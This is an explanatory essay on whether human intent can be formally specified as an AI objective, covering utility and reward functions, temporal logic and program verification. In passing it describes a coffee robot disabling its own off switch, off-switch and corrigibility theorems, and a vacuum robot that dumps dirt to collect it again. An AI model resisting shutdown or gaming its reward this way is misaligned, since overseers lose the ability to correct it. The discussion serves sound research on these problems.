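# Grounding an AI objective in the real world: can natural-language intent be given a formal specification?

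## What is asked when an objective is to be formally specified?

A formal specification is a statement in a language whose exact rules alone determine whether a formal object, such as a number, a program or a chess position, satisfies it. Software engineers write formal specifications to define what a program must compute. An AI system that chooses its own actions needs an objective to choose by, and if people could state that objective formally, they could try to prove in advance how the system will behave. But most of what people want from machines, such as a clean floor or a cup of coffee, is not a formal object. Their intent, meaning what they want to be the case, also includes much that they leave unsaid when they make a request.

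Some objectives are formal from the start. Checkmate is a position in which the player to move has a king under attack and no legal move that ends the attack, and a short program can test any position for it by running through the legal moves. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A formal proof of it would be a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a machine could check a candidate proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find. Similarly, a single query can determine whether a database contains a given row.

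Now take a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, an example that the computer scientist Stuart Russell used in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. Its objective looks just as crisp on paper:

$$U(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if I have coffee in outcome } o \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This has the form of a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. But its value depends entirely on whether "I have coffee" is true, and the formula contains no rule for deciding that. It is unclear whether a cold cup counts, or a bag of beans, or a full mug on a desk that I left an hour ago.

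A user called mlogan raised this question in July 2018 on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, in a post titled *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* The familiar worry about the coffee robot is that it will pursue exactly the objective it has, with terrible results, because that objective is not what its owner really wanted. mlogan points out that somebody must first have given the robot that objective, and that it is unclear what they would concretely have to do, even for a foolish objective that nobody would defend.

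### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines a formal language as a recursively defined collection of strings on a fixed alphabet. A recursive definition starts with the simplest formulas and gives rules for building longer ones from them. One such string is ∃x(Cx & Hax), which is read as "there is an x such that x is C, and a stands in the relation H to x." A program can confirm that the string is well formed from the shapes of the symbols alone. The brackets also remove a kind of ambiguity common in ordinary requests. "Coffee and milk or sugar" has two readings, and in a formal language the writer must pick one. Neither the rules nor the brackets determine what C stands for.

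The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes an interpretation as the added information that makes a sentence true or false. This information specifies which objects the names refer to and which things "there is" ranges over. In the intended interpretation, a is the robot's owner, C picks out portions of coffee, and H means "has". But the sentence is also true if a is the number 7, C picks out the even numbers, and H means "is smaller than", because 8 is even and 7 is smaller than 8. Logicians call an interpretation like this, which makes the sentence true but is not the intended one, an unintended model.

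A utility function scores outcomes, but a robot chooses between acts whose outcomes it cannot be sure of. Expected utility bridges the two. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A. Suppose the kitchen machine works with probability 0.7 and the café round the corner is open with probability 0.9. Using the kitchen machine has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and going to the café has 0.9, so the robot goes to the café. With a utility function of ones and zeros, expected utility is simply the probability of coffee, and anything that raises this probability is an improvement. That is how Russell's robot comes to disable its own off switch.

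The numbers carry more than an order of preference. Let the owner prefer coffee to tea and tea to nothing, and let the robot choose between certain tea and an even chance of coffee or nothing. If tea scores 0.4, the gamble wins by 0.5 to 0.4. If tea scores 0.6, the robot should bring the tea, although the ranking of the three outcomes has not changed. So whoever writes the function has to settle how much better each outcome is, as well as which is better. (Machine learning more often works with a reward function, which gives a number at each step of the agent's interaction and whose sum the agent is built to maximise. The limits of both kinds of function are a subject of their own.)

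The robot has no direct access to outcomes. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) gives the standard picture, in which the agent outputs an action in each cycle and the environment returns a perception, or observation. For the coffee robot, the observation might be a camera frame or the reading of a scale under the mug. A frame showing dark liquid in a mug is compatible with both coffee and cola. To get from frames to coffee, the robot needs a world model, the representation it uses to predict the results of its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) notes that such a model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will work. The coffee robot's model can probably leave out the tides, but it must include something that corresponds to the owner's having coffee, because otherwise the function U has nothing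 to apply to.

### Five routes to a coffee objective

mlogan considers five ways in which somebody might give a machine the coffee function, and finds a conceptual problem with each.

One approach is to assume that the machine understands physics and to define "having coffee" by the location and properties of atoms. This relies on a view that *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls "reductive utility" and argues against, in which possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe and a utility function maps each of them to a number. mlogan can think of bad definitions, such as requiring that the atoms of the owner's body be close to a mixture with the composition of coffee, but sees no way to start writing one that a competent person would accept. He compares the attempt to defining "cat" by properties of pixels, which no researcher would try, and which would make the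 image recogniser unnecessary if it succeeded. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a trained image recogniser is itself an exact function from pixels to verdicts about cats. Nobody wrote that function by hand, as the physical approach would require.

Training by human feedback avoids having to write the objective down. The robot tries things, and after each attempt its owner tells it whether she has coffee. mlogan sets this approach aside as having nothing to do with an objective fixed beforehand, and its advocates would probably agree. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward function from interaction with users because they have only an implicit understanding of the task objective.

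The owner could instead say "now bring me coffee" to a machine that understands language. mlogan considers this circular, because the machine would have to turn sentences into utility functions and be motivated to maximise the results, so its builders would first have to give it *that* objective, which looks far harder to formalise than fetching coffee. The objection is strong against anyone who treats the sentence as a formula to be translated. It is less clearly decisive against the reading in slides by Russell (2019), which treат the instruction as evidence that coffee is worth more to the speaker than the robot would otherwise have supposed, other things being equal. A robot can act on that evidence while it remains unsure about the value of everything else, as long as it leaves everything else as it was. The question of whether machines that understand language still need a formal definition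 is much more pressing with present systems than it was in 2018.

Giving a formalised version of the sentence to a machine that is good at formal systems is even more circular, because it assumes there is a formal predicate for "I have coffee". The lack of such a predicate is what prompted the post.

The last route is an existence proof, which holds that such agents are possible because a human being could decide to slavishly maximise a simple utility function. mlogan answers with a dilemma. Either this person tries to formalise the function and faces the original problem again, or she relies on her intuitions about what it is to have coffee and so isn't pursuing a formal function. The dilemma works against the existence proof, but its second half also implies that a person can reliably fetch coffee without a definition of it, which matters for the other routes.

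In the replies under the post, one commenter described code they had written to insert a row into a database as a kind of specification of the goal. The same commenter observed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, finds winning moves although it probably has no idea what winning is. mlogan agreed that goals about formal systems such as Go or databases are easy to specify, but held that "get me coffee" is different because it relies on pre-theoretical notions of "me" and of having. Chess and databases can involve both goals about a formal system and goals about the world. A chess program's objective concerns positions in its memory, and people make sure these match the physical pieces. But "win the game on table four" is a goal about the world, and so is "make sure the database row is true".

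Another commenter thought that most of the difficulty of AI alignment lies in this problem, usually called ontology identification. The task is to find which parts of a machine's world model correspond to the things the objective is about.

### Defining, pursuing, checking

Discussions of specification often conflate three tasks: defining the objective, getting a machine to pursue it, and checking that the machine does. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, routinely separates them. In the scheme of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and checks whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. The property is an input, so someone has to define it before verification can begin.

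*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes two questions, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" A typical verification theorem has the form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The theorem can be correct and the system can still behave badly, because φ is false of the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. In the paper's example of a wrong ψ, a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and collects it again. A proof that it maximises dirt collected would still succeed. ψ itself can't be verified in the same way, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

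*New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* records that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind made specification one of three areas of technical AI safety, alongside robustness and assurance. According to Analytics India Magazine, the company's researchers distinguish an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint engineers build from) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). Defining the objective is an attempt to close the gap between the wishes and the blueprint. Training is meant to narrow the gap between the blueprint and the behaviour, and checking measures that gap.

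Developers of large language models also divide the work into three tasks. According to *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), they write down principles for the model's behaviour, optimise the model to produce outputs that follow them, and typically leave external guardrails, trained for the purpose, to judge the outputs. The principles are explicit and readable, but they are not formal in the sense above. For example, a rule against content that enables harm comes with no procedure for deciding whether any given answer enables harm. Optimising the model and judging its outputs therefore both depend on how a trained system applies the written principles.

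Whether intent can be formally specified is a question about the first task. The other two matter here mainly because a definition would be of little use if no machine could pursue it or nobody could check it.

### Theorems about functions that nobody can write

mlogan's reason for caring is that much alignment research proves theorems about agents with utility functions, for instance about why simple off switches fail. If nobody can give a machine a formal utility function about the real world, he argues, these theorems have no bearing on real machines, and the whole problem becomes one of training.

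It helps to look at one of the theorems. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, let a robot choose between acting at once, switching itself off, and announcing its plan so that a human can either allow it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth $U_a$ to the human, and the robot has only a probability distribution over $U_a$. Its incentive to announce and wait is

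$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\},$$

where $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead. Say the plan is to brew a pot at midnight, which is worth 1 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2, and switching off has 0. If the robot waits, a rational owner allows the plan in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which gives 0.6, so Δ is 0.4 and the robot leaves its off switch alone. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 1 gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance that the owner will stop it by mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a human who communicates preferences to the robot: if her rationality is bounded, the robot must be uncertain about her utilities if it is to keep its off switch.

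mlogan's dismissal does not fit this theorem well, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume outright that the human cannot write her utility function down correctly. What it does hit is the set-up. The robot in the game maximises the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be, and someone would have to build this aim into a real robot.

Negative results are more robust still. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) concerns corrigibility, which is roughly an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It considers a class of finite models in which the agent has, among other things, a shutdown action and an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. It concludes that no single reward function whose discounted sum the agent maximises can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility across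 that class. Because this rules out every reward function at once, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone could have written a good one.

A more general reply is that a utility function can describe an agent even if nobody built it in. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines an argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that we should expect highly capable AI systems to behave as if they maximised expected utility. If the argument is sound, theorems about maximisers apply to such systems whatever their origin. A comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* similarly treats the function as a map that observers draw to track an agent's behaviour. mlogan grants the point in a footnote, but replies that describing an agent after the fact is different from building one whose function somebody chose and fully specified in advance.

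The reply supports using the theorems to predict behaviour. It gives much less support for using them in design, because a proof that a particular function leads to safe behaviour helps only those who know that their machine has that function. The post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* itself agrees with mlogan on the practical point that, for nearly any goal people would want to give such a system, building in a function over states of the world is "incredibly difficult or impossible", so the system will have to use a learned one. A learned function is still a formal object that a computer evaluates by exact rules, but those rules do not determine whether what it scores highly is the owner having coffee.

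## What can a utility or reward function express?

Even if somebody had defined every basic term of an objective, including "having coffee", the objective could still fail, because some of what people want may not be expressible as a single number for each outcome or each step.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best reason to expect a utility function to capture a person's preferences is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities over outcomes. Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B" and A ~ B for indifference. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms as follows:

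- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides never changes their order.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), where the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

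The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. Writing the function down this way requires the complete preference relation. The person would have to give a break-even probability for every possible outcome, and each outcome is a fully specified state of affairs, not a word like "tea". The theorem therefore proves that coherent preferences have a utility function, but it gives no formula for the function and no rule for extending a few answers to outcomes that nobody has asked about.

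### Any behaviour maximises something

The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome. It can be an entire history, meaning everything the agent observes and does from start to finish. Take a robot that does nothing but spin on the spot, and define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is what this robot does in that situation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

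The robot scores 1 in every environment, so it is a perfect maximiser of u. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground, and attributes the argument to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any record of behaviour is compatible with a utility function that rates it highest. If utility may depend on whole histories, merely saying that a system has a utility function does not rule out any behaviour.

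The claim regains content if the function can depend only on something narrower than whole histories. Suppose an agent pays a cent to swap tea for juice, another to swap juice for milk, and a third to swap milk for tea. It ends up with its original drink and three cents less. If it always prefers more money to less, no function of its drink and its money makes all three swaps worthwhile, but a function of histories can, because it can assign value to the swapping itself. AI Impacts points out that people are often in this position. A traveller who flies out and back has paid an airline to return her to where she started, and she does not feel cheated. The post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. The argument that capable systems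 will act as utility maximisers still needs a premise about what their utilities depend on before it yields any predictions.

This freedom is of little use to someone writing a specification. A function over histories can reproduce any behaviour, but the function above only restates that behaviour, so its author would have to know the right action in every situation beforehand.

### Rewards given step by step

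Reward functions are a tighter format. In reinforcement learning, the environment has states, the agent picks an action in each state, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. With a reward function R, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action and not on what came before. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of such a signal covers everything we mean by goals and purposes.

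A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating rewards as the syntax of a language whose meanings are preferences between policies. It is then a mathematical question which of these preferences the language can express.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a Markov reward can express three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each notion, the paper proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable. Another has two states and requires a different action in each.

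A robot alternates between an upstairs fridge and a downstairs fridge, and in each it puts the milk on the left (L) or the right (R). Its owner wants the same side in both and doesn't mind which. If the robot starts upstairs, the policy "x upstairs, y downstairs" has the value

$$V(x,y) = \frac{R(\text{up},x) + \gamma R(\text{down},y)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Each of the four possible rewards appears once, with the same weight, on both sides of

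$$V(L,L) + V(R,R) = V(L,R) + V(R,L).$$

If both matching policies were better than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of the four numbers expresses the owner's wish, even though the wish is easy to understand.

Such failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies were less alike. The same paper gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward in a known finite environment or determine that none exists. But a task that can be expressed in each of several environments may have no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure where the robot will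 operate may be unable to specify even an expressible task.

### The condition that Markov rewards add

Bowling and colleagues identified exactly what the preferences must be like. They start from preferences over probability distributions of finite histories, and count one policy as better than another if, from some point on, its histories are always preferred. Under the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, some reward always works, as long as it may depend on the past. If u(h) is the utility of the history so far, the reward for a further step t is

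$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Added up, these differences leave only the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, putting a step t in front of a history h must give

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. An earlier event can thus add a constant to the value of whatever follows, and it can shrink the differences between continuations, but it can never reverse their order. The milk preference breaks this condition, because left is the better side downstairs after left upstairs and the worse side after right upstairs.

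Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state includes the side the robot last used, a reward of 1 for repeating it gives the owner what she wants. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general way to add memory, called a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads labels of events and outputs rewards. It keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one, so that standard learning algorithms apply. The paper extends these machines to noisy rewards, such as the price of ore whose purity varies. A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so it cannot check "bring back as many cups as you took out" for an arbitrary number of cups. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) introduces a richer kind of reward machine that can count.

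### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Rewards are more limited when they must rank all policies correctly than when they must only make one policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, note that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. One such reward gives 1 for each action the policy would take. They consider this too weak a test, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. When the whole ordering of policies must be correct, Markov rewards cannot express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive, or modal tasks.

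With several objectives, a single reward can express only a fixed weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express "safety first, and speed only to break ties", or a preference for the policy whose worst score is highest. But *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the milk, one score can compare the use of the left side upstairs with its use downstairs, corrected for discounting. If both that score and its negative must be at least zero, only the two matching policies remain.

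Risk aversion is harder to express. Someone might reasonably prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists represent this caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit adds less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that changing a Markov reward can't transform its return in this way. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns differ only by a shift and a change of unit, so they imply the same attitude to risk. Some environments are exceptions because many of those trajectories cannot occur in them, but a reward built for one such environment may fail elsewhere. The designer can also express caution by adding a running total of the original reward to the state. If the new reward at each step is the increase in the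 utility of that total, then without discounting the new rewards sum to the utility of the final total.

The third class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent *could* do. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any given environment, some reward expresses this, but someone must first work out which states the agent can return from. No single reward expresses it in every environment. This limit matters in practice because an instruction to keep options open is useful mainly in unfamiliar environments.

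### Temporal logic

Many of these wishes are easy to write in linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers have long used to verify systems. Its formulas combine basic propositions, which are true or false at each moment, with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) and operators for time. Gφ means that φ is always true, Fφ that it is eventually true, Xφ that it is true at the next step, and ψ U φ that ψ stays true until φ becomes true. The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. The milk task, which no Markov reward could express, can be written as G *left* ∨ G *right*.

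Take the instruction "Don't leave the house until you've locked the back door, and never have the stove on when nobody is home." A first attempt is

$$(\neg \textit{left-house} \;\mathsf{U}\; \textit{locked}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg(\textit{stove-on} \wedge \textit{house-empty}).$$

This formula is too strict. The operator U requires the door to be locked at some point, so a robot that never leaves the house and never locks the door violates the formula despite doing nothing wrong. Replacing the first bracket with (¬*left-house* U *locked*) ∨ G ¬*left-house* fixes this. Exact meanings make such mistakes detectable but do not prevent them.

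*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that LTL and Markov rewards can each express orderings of policies that the other cannot. A trajectory either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, so when each policy always produces the same trajectory, LTL sorts policies into at most two ranks, while rewards can sort them into many. Abel and Ho list temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards, but there they cite work on reward machines, which can also output graded rewards.

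A discounted reward also cannot stand in for an LTL objective such as "eventually reach the goal". Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 on first arrival. A route that certainly arrives after ten steps is worth 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. A route that arrives after one step with probability one half, and otherwise never, is worth 0.45. The discounted agent therefore chooses the second route, although the first is certain to meet the objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work rules out any general translation of such goals into discounted rewards that preserves even near-optimal policies.

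### What an agent can learn with a guarantee

A formal language can express objectives that no agent can reliably learn to pursue. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied algorithms that, in every environment, find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials that can be bounded without knowing the transition probabilities. They found that such an algorithm exists for a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. This is true of "the light is on now and at the next step", but not of "eventually reach h" or "never reach q".

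The reason is simple enough to show with two unmarked switches. One opens a door and the other jams it for good, but each press has an effect only with probability p. Until something happens, the robot can only guess which switch is which. After N presses, the chance that it has seen anything informative is at most 1 − (1−p)^N, which is below 10 per cent for p = 0.001 and N = 100. To keep the probability of failure down to δ, the robot needs at least

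$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. For δ = 0.1 that is about 1,600 if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot does not know p, no finite number is safe. Yang and colleagues list several ways round this, such as replacing "never" with a fixed number of steps, or telling the algorithm the smallest transition probability in advance.

Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't require knowing that probability. At each stage k, it assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2^k, and it tightens its error margins at the same rate. With probability one, it eventually produces only optimal policies. Their proof covers goals of reaching a target state, and known constructions reduce LTL objectives in general to such goals. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the stage at which the mistakes stop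 depends on unknown features of the environment. An engineer therefore has no guarantee that the robot is ready on any given day.

### Incomplete preferences and prohibitions

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, but people often do neither. Someone may be unable to rank two careers, and still be unable to rank them after a small pay rise in one. If they had been indifferent, the pay rise would have made them prefer that career. No single utility function can represent this inability to rank the two.

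One reply is to require only that the reward match the comparisons the designer actually made, as Abel and colleagues do when they treat a task as a partial ordering. The reward still ranks the remaining pairs, however, and an agent that maximises it will act on rankings nobody chose. The other reply is to define utility over histories. Someone who moves from the better-paid version of the first career to the second, and then to the worse-paid version of the first, has lost money for nothing. An agent that remembers what it gave up can refuse the last step, and a utility function over histories can describe this policy. Such a function captures the person's conduct, but it also ranks options between which she had no preference.

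Prohibitions are difficult for a related reason. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping expected damage at or below 1. Plan A delivers 3 parcels with damage 1. Plan B delivers 5 with damage 2, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. If a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at home, A has an expected 1.5 parcels and 0.5 damage, while B has 2.5 parcels and 1 damage. B is now within the limit, so it is better. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed their order, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can violate both independence and continuity.

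Adding memory to the state helps a reward function express some prohibitions. For example, if the state records whether the robot has ever entered the nursery, the reward can penalise the first entry, whenever it happens. However, if the penalty is finite, the agent will accept a small risk of entering the nursery in return for a large enough gain. A limit on *expected* damage is harder to express, because expected damage is an average over everything that might have happened, which a record of a single run doesn't contain. The designer could restore a utility function by including the odds in the description of each outcome, but this uses the same freedom in describing outcomes that made the spinning robot a maximiser.

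A larger state, several rewards or a different logic can therefore overcome most of the limits in this section, but these changes usually require more memory or restrict what the agent can learn. All of these languages also need someone to supply the basic propositions from outside. Yang and colleagues use a labelling function, which maps each state of the environment to the truth values of propositions such as *house-empty*. The rules of LTL determine what follows if the house is empty, but the labelling function determines whether it counts as empty with a guest asleep upstairs, and none of the theorems constrains how to write that function.

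## What connects the terms of a specification to things in the world?

A labelling function determines whether *house-empty* is true in a given state, but whoever writes the function must rely on something other than the rules of logic to decide. Computer scientists encountered the same difficulty in program verification. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a program proved correct may still fail to do what people intend, for reasons that better proof techniques cannot remove.

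### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Smith's argument rests on five premises:

1. Programmers write a program in terms of a model of the problem, which keeps some features and ignores the rest. A model for dosing a drug probably includes the patient's weight but not her taste in music.
2. They write the specification in terms of the same model. It describes which results are acceptable, while the program gives the steps that produce them.
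3. A proof of correctness establishes that anything that follows the program satisfies the specification. It relates two formal descriptions to each other.
4. Model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations, relates descriptions to models. No theory covers the relation between a model and the world.
5. A computer acts in the world and not in the model. It injects a real drug into a real patient.

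Smith concludes that the proof establishes only "relative consistency", and that computer scientists should stop calling it correctness.

Smith's main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith takes the story from a 1972 book that cites newspaper reports. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith sees no reason to think that a proof would have helped. The designers' model left out the moon, so a specification written in that model's terms would have left it out too.

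His other case is a program that factors numbers. The specification requires the program, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program always returns 1 and C, which the specification allows. If she adds that neither A nor B may be 1, the next version can return −1 and −14. Requiring both to be greater than 1 would prevent that too, but then 13 has no acceptable answer, and she has to decide what she wants for prime numbers.

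The cases illustrate two faults that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark separated, a wrong requirement and a false assumption about the environment. The factoring specification allowed results that the programmer didn't intend. The designers at Thule wanted an alarm for missiles only, but they were wrong about what reflects radar. A coffee objective can fail in either way. Its author can forget to exclude yesterday's coffee, or the robot's world model can fail to distinguish coffee from cola even if she excludes everything she should.

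Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepts that a proof does not in general guarantee what people intend, and says that almost everybody in software engineering agrees. But he denies that this is true of every system, and he rejects Smith's reasons. Some requirements are purely mathematical, such as computing the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, and the subject matter of those programs is mathematics. Even faulty hardware need not invalidate the proof, because the engineer can weaken the claim to "either the hardware has failed or the result is right".

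Ladkin also thinks that Smith uses the word "model" for two different things. One is a physical object, such as a wind-tunnel model that differs from the real aircraft in size and material. The other is a description that leaves things out, which can still be literally true. "My jacket is red" omits the jacket's size, but the size doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. His last objection borrows from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If we only ever perceived ideas of objects, we could never find out whether the ideas resembled the objects. Likewise, if programmers had access only to models, they could not tell a good model from a bad one. They evidently can, so they have some access to the world, and in some cases they could describe it directly.

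The mathematical cases refute the claim that verification can never establish that a system does what people intend. They don't help with the coffee example, and Ladkin counts the missile alarm and the drug dispenser among the systems for which it may be impossible to determine precisely whether they match intent. He is also right about omission, but "my jacket is red" is definitely true or false only if we have settled whether maroon counts as red.

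The argument from Berkeley proves less than Ladkin needs. It shows that people can compare a description with the world, which Smith does not dispute. He mentions that a robot arm can use force sensors to check whether its gripper has closed on the wheel it was reaching for. In the Greenland case, the comparison required someone to look at the sky. Smith denies that such a comparison is part of the proof, and Ladkin's objection does not show otherwise, except where the subject is mathematics.

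Experience with accidents supports Smith on this point. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, many, if not most, software-related accidents happened while the software was doing exactly what its specification required. The column quotes Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who admitted in 1996 that failures had nearly always come from inadequate analysis of requirements or poor management, and hardly ever from the kind of error his research was meant to prevent.

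### Requirements, assumptions and the machine

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave developed a way to write down what a proof about the world would need. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) divides the world into the machine, which is the computer with the software still to be written, and the environment, which is everything the machine is supposed to affect. The two connect through shared phenomena, such as a switch the machine can flip or a sensor it can read.

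This division gives three kinds of statement. A requirement R describes how the customer wants the environment to be. An environment assumption E describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. A machine specification S describes what the machine must do, and it may mention only the shared phenomena, so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything else about the environment. (It is therefore narrower than a formal specification in general.) The engineer's task is to show that

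$$E, S \vdash R,$$

which means that R follows from E and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there, and the machine can neither see the car nor touch it. Four facts about the environment bridge the gap:

- If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can only move vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
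- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- After the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

Under the machine specification, the machine sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits for the sensor at the requested floor to come on, and switches the motor off. In the derivation, the car starts to rise and must pass the point 8.25 inches below the floor, where the sensor comes on. The machine then switches off the motor, and the car rises another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

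Whether this satisfies R depends on what "at the floor" means. Jackson gives no tolerance, but suppose it is a quarter of an inch either way. The car then just meets it, and could stop up to half an inch higher and still do so. At 40 inches (about a metre) per second, the car covers that half inch in 12.5 milliseconds, so S must also limit how long the machine takes to react. If the brakes wear until the car travels 10 inches after the motor goes off, it will stop 1.75 inches above the floor and passengers will trip. The proof is still valid, but E is now false, as the assumptions behind the Thule alarm were.

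Some requirements are easy to formalise but impossible for a machine to meet in its current environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. No sensor in an ordinary lift can tell one passenger from another, so no machine specification could achieve this unless the customer first changed the environment.

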